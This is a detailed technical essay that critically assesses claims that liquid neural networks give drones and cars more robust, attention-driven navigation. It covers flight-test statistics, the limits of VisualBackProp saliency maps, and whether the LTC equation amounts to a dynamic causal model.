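The drone study made the change of scene much larger. Chahine and colleagues recorded long flights between all five objects and cut out each approach to a target as a separate training sequence. They first trained each network on the long flights, the separate approaches and the artificial flights made by cropping, then fine-tuned it on the red chair.

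All six architectures were also trained with the same image augmentation, which, for each sequence, brightened the images by a random amount of up to 40% of the maximum, scaled contrast and colour saturation by random factors between 0.6 and 1.4, and added noise. The networks had therefore been trained on altered light and colour before the tests outside the wood, but not on buildings, windows or brick paving.

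In each test, the drone started about 10 metres from the chair, with the chair equally often on the left, in the centre and on the right of the image. A flight counted as a success if the drone got within two metres and kept the chair in the centre of the frame for ten seconds. It failed if the chair left the view for good or the drone took more than 30 seconds. Because of the time limit, a drone that hovered with the chair in sight but never approached it also failed.

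Each network made 40 flights in each place:

| Network | Training Woods | Alternative Woods | Urban Lawn | Urban Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP (liquid) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| Temporal convolution | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

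The temporal convolutional network hardly ever reached the chair even in the wood where the pilot had flown, so its failures elsewhere don't show how well it transfers. The GRU-ODE did little better. Chahine and colleagues judge both networks incapable of the task, so only the LSTM and the ODE-RNN are useful comparisons.

The best evidence for the liquid networks is the comparison between the CfC and the LSTM. They performed almost equally in the two woods, but the CfC was 27.5 points ahead on the lawn and 40 points ahead on the patio, where the researchers had set out other chairs. The CfC had a clear lead only where the scenery changed, as we would expect if it transferred better. If it simply flew better everywhere, it would have led in the woods too.

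The NCP, by contrast, reached the chair on every flight in the Training Woods but on only 57.5% of flights on the lawn, five points below the LSTM. Its success rate fell by 42.5 points, compared with 20 for the LSTM. On the patio the NCP again beat the LSTM, by 25 points.

Chahine and colleagues nevertheless write that both kinds of liquid network outperformed the other models. Their claim of exclusivity covers liquid networks "both in their differential equation and closed-form representations". On the lawn, that isn't true of the differential-equation form. The two liquid networks differed there by 32.5 points, more than the CfC's lead over the LSTM.

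Patrick Kao had already called this robustness exclusive to liquid networks, in almost the same words, in a 2022 MIT master's thesis, *Robust Flight Navigation with Liquid Neural Networks*. Kao also co-wrote the drone study, so the thesis is not independent confirmation.

### How much forty flights can show

A network that succeeds on 36 of 40 flights might have a true success rate somewhat above or below 90%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express that uncertainty, and it works well even for rates close to 0 or 100%. For a success rate p in n flights, its limits are

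(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the CfC on the lawn, p = 0.9 and n = 40. The centre of the interval comes out at 0.865 and its half-width at 0.095, so the interval runs from 77% to 96%. The same calculation for the three leading networks gives:

| Network | Urban Lawn | Urban Patio |
|---|---|---|
| CfC | 36 of 40 (77 to 96%) | 27 of 40 (52 to 80%) |
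| NCP | 23 of 40 (42 to 71%) | 21 of 40 (37 to 67%) |
| LSTM | 25 of 40 (47 to 76%) | 11 of 40 (16 to 43%) |

The CfC's interval lies just above the LSTM's on the lawn and further above it on the patio. Combining the Wilson limits gives an interval for the CfC's advantage of 9 to 44 percentage points on the lawn and 18 to 57 on the patio. Forty flights are enough to show that this CfC did better than this LSTM, but too few to estimate the difference precisely.

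On the lawn, the NCP's success rate could be anywhere from 25 percentage points below the LSTM's to 16 points above it. On the patio, the NCP probably did better than the LSTM, by between 4 and 44 points. Over the two urban sites together, the CfC succeeded on 63 of 80 flights, the NCP on 44 and the LSTM on 36. The NCP's combined lead over the LSTM was 10 points, with an interval from −5 to 25, so these flights don't establish that it transfers better than an LSTM.

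All these intervals treat the flights as independent. Flights on the same afternoon share the same sun and wind, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

A more serious limit is that each row of the results most likely represents a single trained network. For each architecture, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and Chahine and colleagues took the one with the lowest training and validation loss as the "final tested model". Forty flights by one CfC measure how well that network flies, but another CfC trained the same way might fly better or worse. The loss used to choose each model also came from recordings, which had already proved a poor guide to flight performance.

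### Longer distances, turned chairs and moving targets

The drone study also changed the task itself. In a range test in the Training Woods, each network made ten flights from each of three distances, starting 10, 20 or 30 metres from a chair in the shade. At 10 metres, the CfC, the NCP and the LSTM succeeded every time. At 20 metres, the CfC succeeded nine times, the NCP five times and the LSTM never. At 30 metres, the CfC succeeded twice, the NCP once and the other networks never.

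At 20 metres, the difference is clear even with so few flights, because the CfC's interval (60 to 98%) doesn't overlap the LSTM's (0 to 28%). Since the wood was familiar, these flights tested whether the networks could pick out and approach a smaller, dimmer chair, not whether they could cope with a new background. At 30 metres, two successes against none is too small a difference to interpret.

The published figures for the range test give the temporal convolutional network a 5% success rate at 10 metres, which must be an error because ten flights can only produce multiples of 10%. Chahine and colleagues also write at one point that all the non-liquid networks failed at 20 metres, though they credit the ODE-RNN with one success at that distance. Neither error affects the comparison between the CfC and the LSTM, but in samples this small, one miscounted flight can noticeably change a success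 rate.

On the lawn, the researchers turned the chair by 90 and 180 degrees, then covered half of it with a black curtain. When the chair was turned, the CfC's success rate fell by only about a tenth, and it still reached the chair on more than 80% of flights. The LSTM's rate halved at both angles. The NCP's rate fell by about 40% at 90 degrees, which works out to roughly 35% success, compared with about 31% for the LSTM. At 180 degrees, the NCP flew about as well as it did with the chair upright.

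The curtain reversed the pattern between the liquid networks. The NCP did slightly better than before, while the CfC's success rate fell by about a third to 60%, leaving the two nearly level. The LSTM's rate fell by 60%, to about 25%. The ODE-RNN kept its usual rate, which was only 17.5%.

In the hiking test, the drone had to reach three chairs in turn, with a blue bin, a yellow chair and two other red chairs nearby. The CfC completed 14 of 20 hikes and the LSTM completed six. The difference of 40 percentage points is large for 20 attempts each, with a confidence interval of roughly 9 to 62 points.

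However, success on the hike also depended on each network's saliency map. A separate program monitored the map and, when a bright patch grew large enough, took over and flew the drone 1.6 metres upwards so that the next chair could come into view. A network that flew well but produced a faint or scattered map could reach a chair without triggering this climb. The test therefore favoured networks with clear saliency maps, whether or not clear maps go with better flying. The description of the conditions is also confusing, since it mentions extremely bright sunlight with glare off the chairs and, a few lines later, a cloudy day.

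In another demonstration, the researchers placed three chairs in a triangle with 10-metre sides. The CfC flew the drone around the triangle four times before they stopped it. The program turned the drone 120 degrees at each chair. The researchers tested only the CfC on this course.

In the last flight test, a person moved the chair round a figure-of-eight course with stops five metres apart. On the lawn, the CfC followed it for an average of 8.8 stops and the LSTM for 5.8. These averages exclude flights on which the network never started to follow the chair. On a sports field in strong wind and glaring sun, only the CfC, the NCP and the LSTM started to follow it. The CfC started more than twice as often as either of the others, but once they were following, the liquid networks got only slightly further than the LSTM.

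Chahine and colleagues also ran a stress test on recorded images instead of new flights. They changed the images' brightness, contrast, saturation or noise and calculated how far the resulting commands would have taken the drone from its original path. The CfC deviated least under all four changes. The LSTM was among the steadiest of the other networks, although it did much worse than the CfC on the patio. A small deviation does not prove skill, because a network whose commands did not depend on the images would not deviate at all.

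These tests support the first step of the argument fairly well for the CfC, which outperformed the LSTM in nearly every new condition, often by a wide margin. The NCP's results were mixed. It beat the LSTM from 20 metres and behind the curtain, roughly matched it with the chair at 90 degrees, and did no better on the lawn.

### From a simulated room to a real lawn

A year later, Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained networks entirely in simulation and then ran them on a real drone (*Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, 2024). They took 430 photographs of an indoor flight room with a phone and turned them into a 3D model by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as millions of soft coloured blobs that can be redrawn from any viewpoint. They added a red ball and a blue ball to the model.

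The drone had to fly up to a ball, stop, and turn left if it was red or right if it was blue. A simple controller with access to the ball's position generated the demonstrations. Many began with the ball at the edge of the image, so the training data included plenty of examples of recovering from a bad position.

Quach and colleagues used only CfCs as liquid networks, and trained them on images taken at different rates. One was trained on images taken at irregular rates between 1 and 10 per second, and two others on images taken at steady rates of 3 and 9 per second. The LSTM was also trained on 3 images per second, close to the real drone's rate of about 2.6. The LSTM's recurrent core had 308,000 parameters, 25 times as many as each liquid core.

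The first real flights took place in the room the simulation was built from, with cardboard discs in place of the balls. Each network made 40 attempts. The CfC trained on irregular intervals succeeded on 75%, the other two CfCs on 55% each and the LSTM on 12.5%. On a campus lawn, which none of the networks had trained on, the irregular-interval CfC succeeded on 50% of 40 flights (95% confidence interval 35 to 65%) and the LSTM on none (0 to 9%).

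Those outdoor figures are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare networks with different training data. A fairer comparison is between the LSTM and the CfC that also trained on 3 images per second, which Quach and colleagues report only for indoor tests. The CfC still had a large lead there, 55% to 12.5%. The 20-point gap between the two CfCs came from the training data, since both had the same kind of core.

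The LSTM had already failed indoors, where it succeeded on only an eighth of its flights in a copy of its training room. Those flights showed that it coped badly with the move from simulated images and physics to real ones. Its success rate had little room to fall, so the 0% it scored outdoors adds little to that finding.

Even the liquid network's 50% should be interpreted cautiously, because the task ends with a choice between two turns. A drone that always reached the target and then turned at random would also succeed half the time. On the lawn, the CfC succeeded with 40% of the red targets and 60% of the blue ones. The most common errors Quach and colleagues saw in real flights were losing sight of the target and turning the wrong way after a good approach, but they do not report how often each occurred on the lawn.

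In another test, Quach and colleagues trained the four networks on the plain graphics of a basic simulator and tested them in the photographic version of the room. All four did badly. The irregular-interval CfC, the best of the four in real flights, completed the first target in only 3% of 100 runs. The LSTM managed 6%, the CfC trained at 3 images per second 9%, and the CfC trained at 9 per second 23%, succeeding only on red targets. Liquid cells did not remove the need for suitable training data in this test. Quach and colleagues conclude that photorealistic training images are crucial. They also write that large shifts still call for domain randomization, which means varying the scenery during training so that the network cannot rely on it.

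Trained copies of the same network can perform very differently. Quach and colleagues trained the irregular-interval CfC five times with the same settings and tested each copy on long hikes in the basic simulator. The copies reached 94.4, 94.2, 7.2, 5.1 and 4.5 targets on average. Five LSTMs that received the time between images as an extra input reached between 0.6 and 9.9. The liquid networks averaged 41.1 targets overall and the LSTMs 6.0, but three of the five liquid copies fell within the LSTMs' range.

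A single mistake can end a hike, so hikes magnify small differences. On a test with one target in a corner of the image, the same five liquid copies succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time, with an average of 89%. Five ordinary LSTMs averaged 95%, so the LSTM could learn the basic manoeuvre in simulation.

For the real flights, Quach and colleagues again trained each network five times and used the copy with the lowest validation loss. A 27-point spread between copies is about as large as the CfC's lead over the LSTM on the lawn in the earlier drone study. This doesn't show that the lead was luck, but testing several copies of each network would have made the lead much more convincing.

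### Tests by other groups

No group independent of the inventors appears to have repeated the camera flights. One could, because Chahine and colleagues published their code and training recordings, including a separate set with only the chair. Two outside groups have tested liquid networks on drones in other ways, and both published their results in 2026.

In *LNN-Fly*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained drones in simulation to avoid obstacles using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. They were mainly presenting their own modified liquid cell, but they also compared a standard CfC with an LSTM. The networks learned with about 30 updates per second. The researchers then slowed the updates or made the drone reuse old scans, and ran 20 simulated flights in each condition.

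With normal timing, both networks succeeded on all 20 flights. When a new scan arrived only every fifth update, the CfC succeeded on 17 and the LSTM on 11. At 8 updates per second with equally stale scans, the CfC succeeded on 13 and the LSTM on 5. At 5 updates per second, the LSTM failed every flight, while the CfC succeeded on half its flights if every scan was fresh. The CfC did at least as well as the LSTM in every condition.

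This is good independent evidence that a CfC copes better with irregular timing. Knowing how much time has passed probably matters a great deal. When Huang and colleagues made their own network assume a constant interval, its successes at 5 updates per second fell from 12 to 5. The test provides much less evidence about ignoring scenery, because a LiDAR scan contains distances to obstacles but no colours or textures, which leaves far fewer irrelevant features for a network to rely on.

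In *LiquidMPPI*, Nazarians, Karapetyan and Hakobyan (2026) used liquid networks to predict how a small drone will move, not to process images or choose commands. A separate controller uses the predictions to compare thousands of possible command sequences. The researchers trained the networks on a simple mathematical model of the drone, then tested them without retraining in a more realistic simulator and on a real drone.

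With eight units, the LSTM failed on 99 of 100 simulated flights along a demanding wave-shaped path, while the CfC, the LTC and a neural differential-equation model without liquid cells each completed all 100. With 32 units, the LSTM completed every flight, and the only failure was by an LTC. The larger networks also had ten times as much initial training data, so the LSTM's improvement could be due to its size, the extra data or both.

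The CfC and the LTC again behaved differently. In easier simulated flights with 32 units, the CfC had about half the LSTM's tracking cost, a measure of how far a drone strays from its intended path and motion, while the LTC had nearly three times the LSTM's. On the real drone, an eight-unit CfC completed all five of the easier paths, while an LSTM of the same size completed only one. Both completed the wave-shaped path, where the CfC's average position error was about 19% smaller. Nazarians and colleagues describe these real flights as demonstrations and do not claim that they show statistical reliability.

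## Whether saliency maps show attention to the task

In most of the flight tests, the CfC reached the chair more often than the LSTM. The second step of the argument is that the CfC did better because liquid networks attend to the chair and ignore its surroundings. Nearly all the evidence for this explanation consists of saliency maps made with a single method, VisualBackProp.

### How VisualBackProp draws a map

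Engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia and their colleagues developed VisualBackProp to debug self-driving cars, so it had to run in real time. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through a series of layers. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter finds its pattern. The grids of deeper layers contain less irrelevant information but are coarser. As Bojarski, Firner and colleagues explain in *VisualBackProp* (2016), the method combines the selectivity of the deep layers with the detail of the shallow ones:

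1. Average all the feature maps in each layer, which leaves one grid per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest grid to the size of the grid one layer closer to the image.
3. Multiply the two grids point by point.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next grid, and repeat until the result is as large as the image.
5. Scale the numbers to between 0 and 1 and display them as brightness.

For example, a strip of image four positions long might have a first-layer averaged grid of 1, 4, 4, 2 and a deeper-layer grid, half as long, of 3, 0.5. Enlarging the deeper grid to match gives 3, 3, 0.5, 0.5, and multiplying the two grids position by position gives 3, 12, 2, 1. Dividing by the largest value gives 0.25, 1, 0.17, 0.08. The first layer responded equally to the second and third positions, but only the second stays bright because the deeper layer responded more strongly there.

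Bojarski and colleagues also compare the result with a more exact measure of how much a pixel X contributes to the last convolutional layer:

contribution = γ(X) · Σ Π w · a/(a + b)

VisualBackProp value = c · γ(X) · Σ Π a

Here γ(X) is the pixel's value and c is a constant. The sum runs over all paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, and the product runs over the connections along each path. Each connection has a weight w and leads to a neuron with activation a and bias b. VisualBackProp multiplies activations and leaves out the weights, which makes it fast. Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small in practice when the filters are small.

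The activations are never negative, so the map cannot show whether a region pushes the steering left or right. A drone that turned away from chairs could have the same bright patch on its map as one that turned towards them.

### The part of the network the maps leave out

Both formulas stop at the last convolutional layer. In the drone networks, that layer is in the vision head, and the recurrent core that computes the commands comes after it. Chahine and colleagues drew their maps from the vision head alone.

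The map of a given image therefore depends only on the head. Replacing every weight in the trained core with a random number would leave that map unchanged, although the drone could no longer fly. The map also doesn't reflect the core's memory, so an image produces the same map whether the drone has just taken off or has been approaching the chair for 20 seconds.

A head might have two filters, one that responds to the chair and one that responds to a window, each with a value of 4. Averaging the two feature maps gives both places a brightness of 2. The drone steers by the chair if the core gives the chair filter a weight of 1 and the window filter a weight of 0, and by the window if the weights are swapped, but the map is the same in both cases.

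*Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021), a study of imitation learning for small vehicles, raises the same objection. VisualBackProp ignores the layers after the convolutional ones, so it may miss the region that contributes to the output.

Chahine and colleagues gave all their networks heads of the same design, so they take differences between the trained heads to reflect what each core learned to extract from the images. This is reasonable, since the head trains through the core and is unlikely to develop a good chair filter unless the commands depended on that filter at some point in training. A bright chair in the saliency map is therefore indirect evidence that the core once used the chair, but much weaker evidence of what the core does with the chair on an unfamiliar lawn.

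### Keeping lane on a private track

The claim about attention goes back to the 2020 driving study. According to ISTA's *New deep learning models*, the researchers collected many hours of human driving around Boston and tested the 19-neuron controller on a real car. According to the researchers' notes on GitHub, they trained the networks for the car test only on recordings of a human driving on the private track where the test took place. The track was narrower than public roads and had no lane markings, and none of the networks trained on public roads, including the liquid one, drove well there.

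The distribution shift in the car test came from random noise in the camera images, not from a new place. The researchers added noise with variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They compared the NCP with a convolutional network without memory, an LSTM and an ordinary continuous-time recurrent network. For each network, they counted crashes as the noise increased and measured how much the saliency map changed, using the structural similarity index, which equals 1 when two images are identical.

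In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner and colleagues report that the NCP was more robust than much larger networks, while the LSTM drove poorly once there was noise. The researchers chose by hand which version of each network to test, weighing a low validation loss against how well they expected it to generalise, so the comparison depends partly on their judgement.

The NCP's map was bright at the curbside and the horizon, the pattern that Hasani called unique among AI systems. But three years earlier, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) presented similar maps of PilotNet, a convolutional network with no recurrent core. PilotNet's maps highlighted lane markings and, on unmarked roads, parked cars or the grass at the road's edge. They did not highlight the line of a pedestrian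 crossing, which is irrelevant to steering. Evidently, a standard network trained on human driving can develop a sensible map too.

In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) compared the saliency maps of nine kinds of recurrent core on a similar lane-keeping task. Each core had 19 densely connected neurons and learned from a human driver's recordings. In summer scenes, the LSTM's map included irrelevant parts of the image. The LTC's map was mostly on the road, as were those of the ordinary continuous-time network and the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM. In winter scenes, the GRU's map also spread to unimportant areas off the road, and the focus generally moved from the road to the roadside. The training data covered both seasons, so winter was not a distribution shift.

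These results somewhat favor the liquid networks, most clearly over the LSTM. But the cleaner maps did not always come with better predictions. On recorded data, the LTC had a higher error than the LSTM (0.181 against 0.145), although its error was slightly lower when sharp turns were weighted more heavily (0.010 against 0.011).

Farsang and Grosu then added noise and compared 1,600 pairs of clean and noisy maps for each season. An extension of the LTC in which the input controls the cell's speed through two mechanisms produced the steadiest maps. Cells with only one of these mechanisms, called liquid capacitance, did about as well as standard gated networks, so the type of liquid cell seems to matter a good deal.

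A saliency map can stay stable under noise while highlighting something irrelevant to the task. If a network's map always highlights a hedge, even when noise is added, the similarity score will be close to 1. The score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of behaviour. *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses* (2024), an earlier study of liquid cells, compared both saliency maps and driving ability under added noise.

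The researchers have also looked inside the core. Hasani told AIhub that they could identify the role of every cell in any driving decision. Farsang and Grosu found that the activity of LTC cells changed smoothly with the bends in the road, while that of LSTM cells was more scattered. They quantified this by correlating each cell's activity with the network's own steering output. But a cell would follow the bends whether the network detected them from the kerb, the parked cars or the hedge, so the correlation doesn't show which of these the network used.

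### Red cubes and camping chairs

In the simulated drone flights, Vorbach and colleagues found that only the NCP's map picked out the red cube the drone was flying towards. The LSTM's maps were sensitive to lighting. When the drone had to chase a moving marker, the CT-GRU's map again did not pick out the target.

Vorbach and colleagues concluded that only the NCP had captured the causal structure of the task. They call the mapping from pixels to navigation causal if one can explain and intervene at each step to see how the pixels determine the decisions, but drawing a saliency map involves no intervention.

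The maps did not predict success very well. The CT-GRU reached the static cube nearly as often as the NCP in clear weather, and more often in light rain. Either the CT-GRU found the cube without attending to it, which is hard to believe, or VisualBackProp failed to show something the CT-GRU was using.

Chahine and colleagues report that, on the real drone, the saliency maps of both liquid networks were much more sensitive to the chair from the start of the flight than those of the other networks. They show example frames but give no score, such as the share of each map's brightness that falls on the chair.

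The hiking test provides better support, at least for the CfC. Moving on to the next chair required a large bright patch in the saliency map. On every hike the CfC completed, a patch must therefore have grown large at each chair in turn, even with other red chairs nearby, so its vision head clearly picked out the chairs.

### A bright chair and a wrong turn

Two other findings in the drone study make it hard to explain how well the networks flew by their saliency maps. Chahine and colleagues observed that adding altered images and artificial flights to the training data (data augmentation) drastically improved the maps of all the networks, making them stable and centred on the target. Yet most of the networks still flew badly in new places.

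They also describe flights in which the LSTM's vision head detected the chair but the drone flew away from it or chose a different object. These flights failed despite good saliency maps, so a map centred on the target is not sufficient for transfer.

If augmentation gave every network a saliency map centred on the chair, better maps can explain only part of the CfC's lead over the LSTM. Some of the difference must arise after the vision head, in a part of the network that VisualBackProp does not map.

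Chahine and colleagues suggest in reply that the LSTM's head and core may have mismatched representations, so that the core misuses good features. They say the two are better aligned in the liquid networks. This hypothesis is plausible, but their stated reason for believing it is that the liquid networks performed the navigation task more robustly, which is the result that alignment is supposed to explain. Testing the hypothesis would require measuring alignment separately from flight performance.

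One way to get it would be to exchange the vision heads. Simply plugging one network's head into another's core would not work, because the 17th of the 128 features might stand for the edge of a chair in one head and a patch of sky in the other. The researchers would instead have to freeze a trained head, so that it could no longer change, and train a new core on top of it. With one head from a CfC network and one from an LSTM network, and a new core of each type for each head, there would be four combinations to fly on the lawn:

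- If the CfC's advantage lies in the features its head has learned, a new LSTM core should fly well with the head from the CfC network.
- If the advantage lies in how the core uses features, a new CfC core should fly well with either head.
- If the advantage depends on the head and core adjusting to each other during training, all four combinations should do worse than the original CfC network.

Since copies of the same network can differ a great deal, each combination would need several training seeds.

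### How to test a saliency map

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, which should change any map that explains the network's decisions. Some maps did change, including those based on plain gradients. Other methods, such as guided backpropagation, produced almost the same map until the randomization reached the lowest layers. The researchers also showed that a simple edge detector, which has learned nothing, can produce images that look like convincing explanations.

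They did not test VisualBackProp, but randomizing the recurrent core of the drone networks cannot change its map. Randomizing the head would be more interesting. Even untrained filters respond to edges and contrast, and a red chair on a green lawn has plenty of both, so the map could highlight the chair without any training. Chahine and colleagues' comparison partly guards against this problem because all the heads had the same design. If contrast alone made the chair bright, it should have been equally bright for every network.

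*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) tested saliency maps for agents that play Atari games by changing the scene. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel through it. Saliency maps are often bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. If so, the bright area should move when the tunnel does. Atrey and colleagues moved the tunnel sideways, and the bright area did not reliably follow. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about an agent, but that experiments must then test them.

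VisualBackProp has passed one such experiment. In the PilotNet study, Bojarski and colleagues split each of 200 road images into the bright regions of its map, plus a 30-pixel margin, and the background. They then slid one part sideways while keeping the other still. Sliding the bright regions changed the steering almost as much as sliding the whole image, while sliding the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that PilotNet used the bright regions to steer. The result may not hold for a network with a recurrent core, least of all for the LSTM that flew away from a chair its head had detected.

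*Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) describes a related check for a driving network with a built-in attention mechanism. The researchers grouped the areas of high attention into blobs, then removed one blob at a time and measured the effect on the steering. Keeping only the blobs that affected the steering produced a simpler and more accurate map.

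The PilotNet test would suit the drone networks. They were trained on artificial flights to turn by 0.01 for every pixel between the chair and the centre of the frame. Moving the chair 20 pixels across the images should therefore change the turning command by about 0.2, and moving only the background should hardly change it. Because the core has a memory, the researchers would have to shift whole sequences rather than single frames. But they could run the test on existing recordings and compare the CfC and the LSTM on the same images.

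They could also test the core directly by fixing one of its 128 inputs at its average value and measuring how much the commands change. The group is familiar with this kind of ablation. *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (Hasani, 2020), a doctoral thesis at TU Wien, used ablation to relate the behaviour of cells in recurrent networks to the networks' accuracy.

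### Bright, used and pursued

The phrase "attends to the chair" can mean that the chair is bright on the saliency map, that the network uses the chair to choose its commands, or that reaching the chair is the network's goal. The published accounts shift between these meanings, but each needs separate evidence.

The bright chair on the saliency map shows that the vision head responds to the chair. For the CfC, the example frames and the hikes are good evidence of this.

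The network uses the chair if moving the chair would change its commands. The best evidence that it does comes from the flights, not the maps. On the lawn, the CfC usually reached the chair although the chair's starting position in the image varied, which would be very hard to do without using the chair's position. The figure-of-eight test, in which the CfC followed a chair that a person was carrying, also supports this. Neither test can show that the network used *only* the chair. A background that is dark on the map may still affect the commands, as it did slightly even in PilotNet.

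A network can also use something without having the goal of reaching it. The lane-keeping network may well use the horizon to steer, but reaching the horizon isn't its goal. The drone is supposed to reach the same object that its network uses, so it is easy to confuse using the object with having the goal of reaching it.

Even a saliency map that is bright only on the chair doesn't show which goal the network learned, because the same pixels contain the chair's red colour, its shape and its strong contrast with the grass. A network that flies to chairs and one that flies to anything red would both have that bright patch. Only a cue-conflict test, which puts the colour and the shape in different places, could distinguish them.

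## Whether the equations make a liquid network a causal model

The third step of the argument, that the architecture causes the robustness, also has a mathematical defence. Unlike saliency maps, which are evidence about a network after training, this defence would hold for an LTC before anyone trained it. Vorbach and colleagues argue that the LTC equation has the form of a causal model and that the equations of rival networks do not. *Simulation Intelligence* (2021), a survey of computational methods for science, repeats the claim that LTCs satisfy the properties of a causal model and that neural ODEs, networks whose state follows a learned differential equation, do not.

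The argument starts from a resemblance between the LTC equation and that of a dynamic causal model, which is used in brain imaging. In 2020, Hasani and colleagues wrote only that the two "might resemble" each other. A year later, Vorbach and colleagues made the much stronger claim that "LTCs are Dynamic Causal Models."

### Dynamic causal models in brain imaging

A brain scanner can show that activity in two regions rises and falls together, but not which region influences the other. Karl Friston, Lee Harrison and Will Penny presented a method for estimating such influences in *Dynamic causal modelling* (2003). Its central equation is

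dx/dt = (A + I·B)·x + C·I

Here x lists the activity of the regions and I is the input, such as a word on a screen. The matrix A gives each region's influence on the others when there is no input, and B describes how much the input changes these influences. C describes how strongly the input drives each region directly.

Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues (2019), in *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1*, analyze an experiment on four regions of the frontal lobes. Volunteers judged the meaning of words and pictures, or did a control task that required only perception. Suppose A gave one connection a strength of 0.4 per second, and B added 0.2 for words. The strength would then be 0.6 while a word was on the screen and 0.4 otherwise. If the word also excited one of the regions directly, that effect would belong in C.

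The term "causal" is reasonable here partly because the experimenters choose the inputs. A volunteer's brain doesn't affect when the next word appears, so a consistent change in activity after each word is probably an effect of the word. The model also describes something outside itself, the brain in the scanner.

Even so, researchers don't treat the form of the equation as proof that they have found the right causes, because a model with a wrong connection has the same form as the correct model. They fit several models with different connections to the scans and compare how well each one balances accuracy against complexity.

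Choosing among the models is hard. Four regions have 12 possible one-way connections between them, which allows 4,096 wiring patterns even before considering B or C. Rosa, Friston and Penny (2012) write in *Post-hoc selection of dynamic causal models* that the method began as a way to compare a few biologically motivated models, but that researchers had started to search through very large numbers of them. Critics objected to the rapid growth in the number of candidates, the selection procedure and the validity of the models. The dispute continued in *Response to commentaries on our paper* (Lohmann, Erfurth and colleagues, 2013). Later that year, a participant in an online discussion that Poldrack (2013) published called the theory mostly reasonable but was sceptical about how people applied it to brain scans, especially those who ran the software without understanding it.

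### The proof, premise by premise

Vorbach and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that an LTC forms a dynamical causal model if f is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that its steepness has a fixed limit. The reasoning has four parts:

1. The equation has a unique solution. Given a starting state and a stream of inputs, the cell can follow only one path, so its past determines its near future.
2. The input drives the state directly, so the equation has a coefficient C. Vorbach and colleagues call this an external intervention.
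3. The input changes how the state affects its own rate of change, so the equation has a coefficient B. They call this an internal intervention.
4. A system with these properties is a dynamic causal model.

For the calculation, let a small a stand for the constant level that the LTC equation called A, since A is now a matrix. The rate of change of one cell is

F = −x/τ + f · (a − x), with f = tanh(Wr·x + W·I + β)

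The weights Wr and W apply to the state and the input, β is a constant, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. C is the slope of F with respect to the input when x = 0. B measures how the input changes the slope of F with respect to x:

C = W · (1 − f²) · a

B = −W · (1 − f²) · [2·Wr·f·(a − x) + 1]

For a cell with Wr = W = a = 1 and β = 0, at x = 0 and with an input of 0.5, f is 0.46, C is 0.79 and B is −1.51. Because B is negative, a stronger input pulls the state back harder as x grows. This change of speed makes the cell liquid.

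The algebra is correct, although the proof writes out B and C without showing that they are nonzero. They vanish if W is zero, but that will hardly ever happen in a trained network. The first three parts therefore hold for practically any LTC, but the fourth is much harder to accept.

### Other recurrent networks pass the same test

Vorbach and colleagues say that a neural ODE cannot account for external interventions because its equation has no input term. The equation they print, dx/dt = f(x, t, θ), where θ stands for the trained weights, does lack one, and so does their equation for the ordinary continuous-time recurrent network. An earlier version of the paper left the input out of all three displayed equations, including the one for the liquid time-constant network (LTC). The final version adds it only to the LTC equation.

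A controller with no input could not see. The rival networks received the same camera images as the liquid one, and some of them reached the target fairly often. The usual equation for an ordinary continuous-time network does include an input, as in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of neural computation. With the input in place, the equation and its coefficients are

F = −x/τ + tanh(Wr·x + W·I + β)

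C = W · (1 − f²)

B = −2 · W · Wr · f · (1 − f²)

Here f is again the tanh term. Its slope never exceeds 1, so the solution is unique. C is non-zero whenever W is, and with non-zero weights, B is zero only if the expression inside the tanh is exactly zero. The ordinary network therefore passes the test nearly everywhere.

A continuous-time gated unit does too. In a simple version, a gate q sets how fast the state moves towards a level m, and both depend on the input:

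dx/dt = q · (m − x), with q = σ(w·I) and m = tanh(v·I)

C = w · q · (1 − q) · m + v · q · (1 − m²)

B = −w · q · (1 − q)

The sigmoid σ always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so B is never zero unless the weight w is. In this respect the gated unit passes more reliably than the LTC, because the square bracket in the LTC's B can equal zero for some states. With every weight (and a) set to 1, β at 0 and the state at 0, the three cells compare as follows:

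| Cell | C at input 0.5 | B at input 0.5 | B at input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTC | 0.79 | −1.51 | −1.00 |
| Ordinary continuous-time | 0.79 | −0.73 | 0 |
| Gated | 0.60 | −0.24 | −0.25 |

The zero in the last column reflects a real difference. In an LTC, the input acts directly on the rate at which the state fades, while in the ordinary network B comes only from the bend in the tanh curve, which is straight at its centre. But even a small non-zero β makes the ordinary network's B non-zero there. A purely linear network fails the test everywhere because its B is always zero. Proposition 1 therefore separates linear networks from most non-linear ones.

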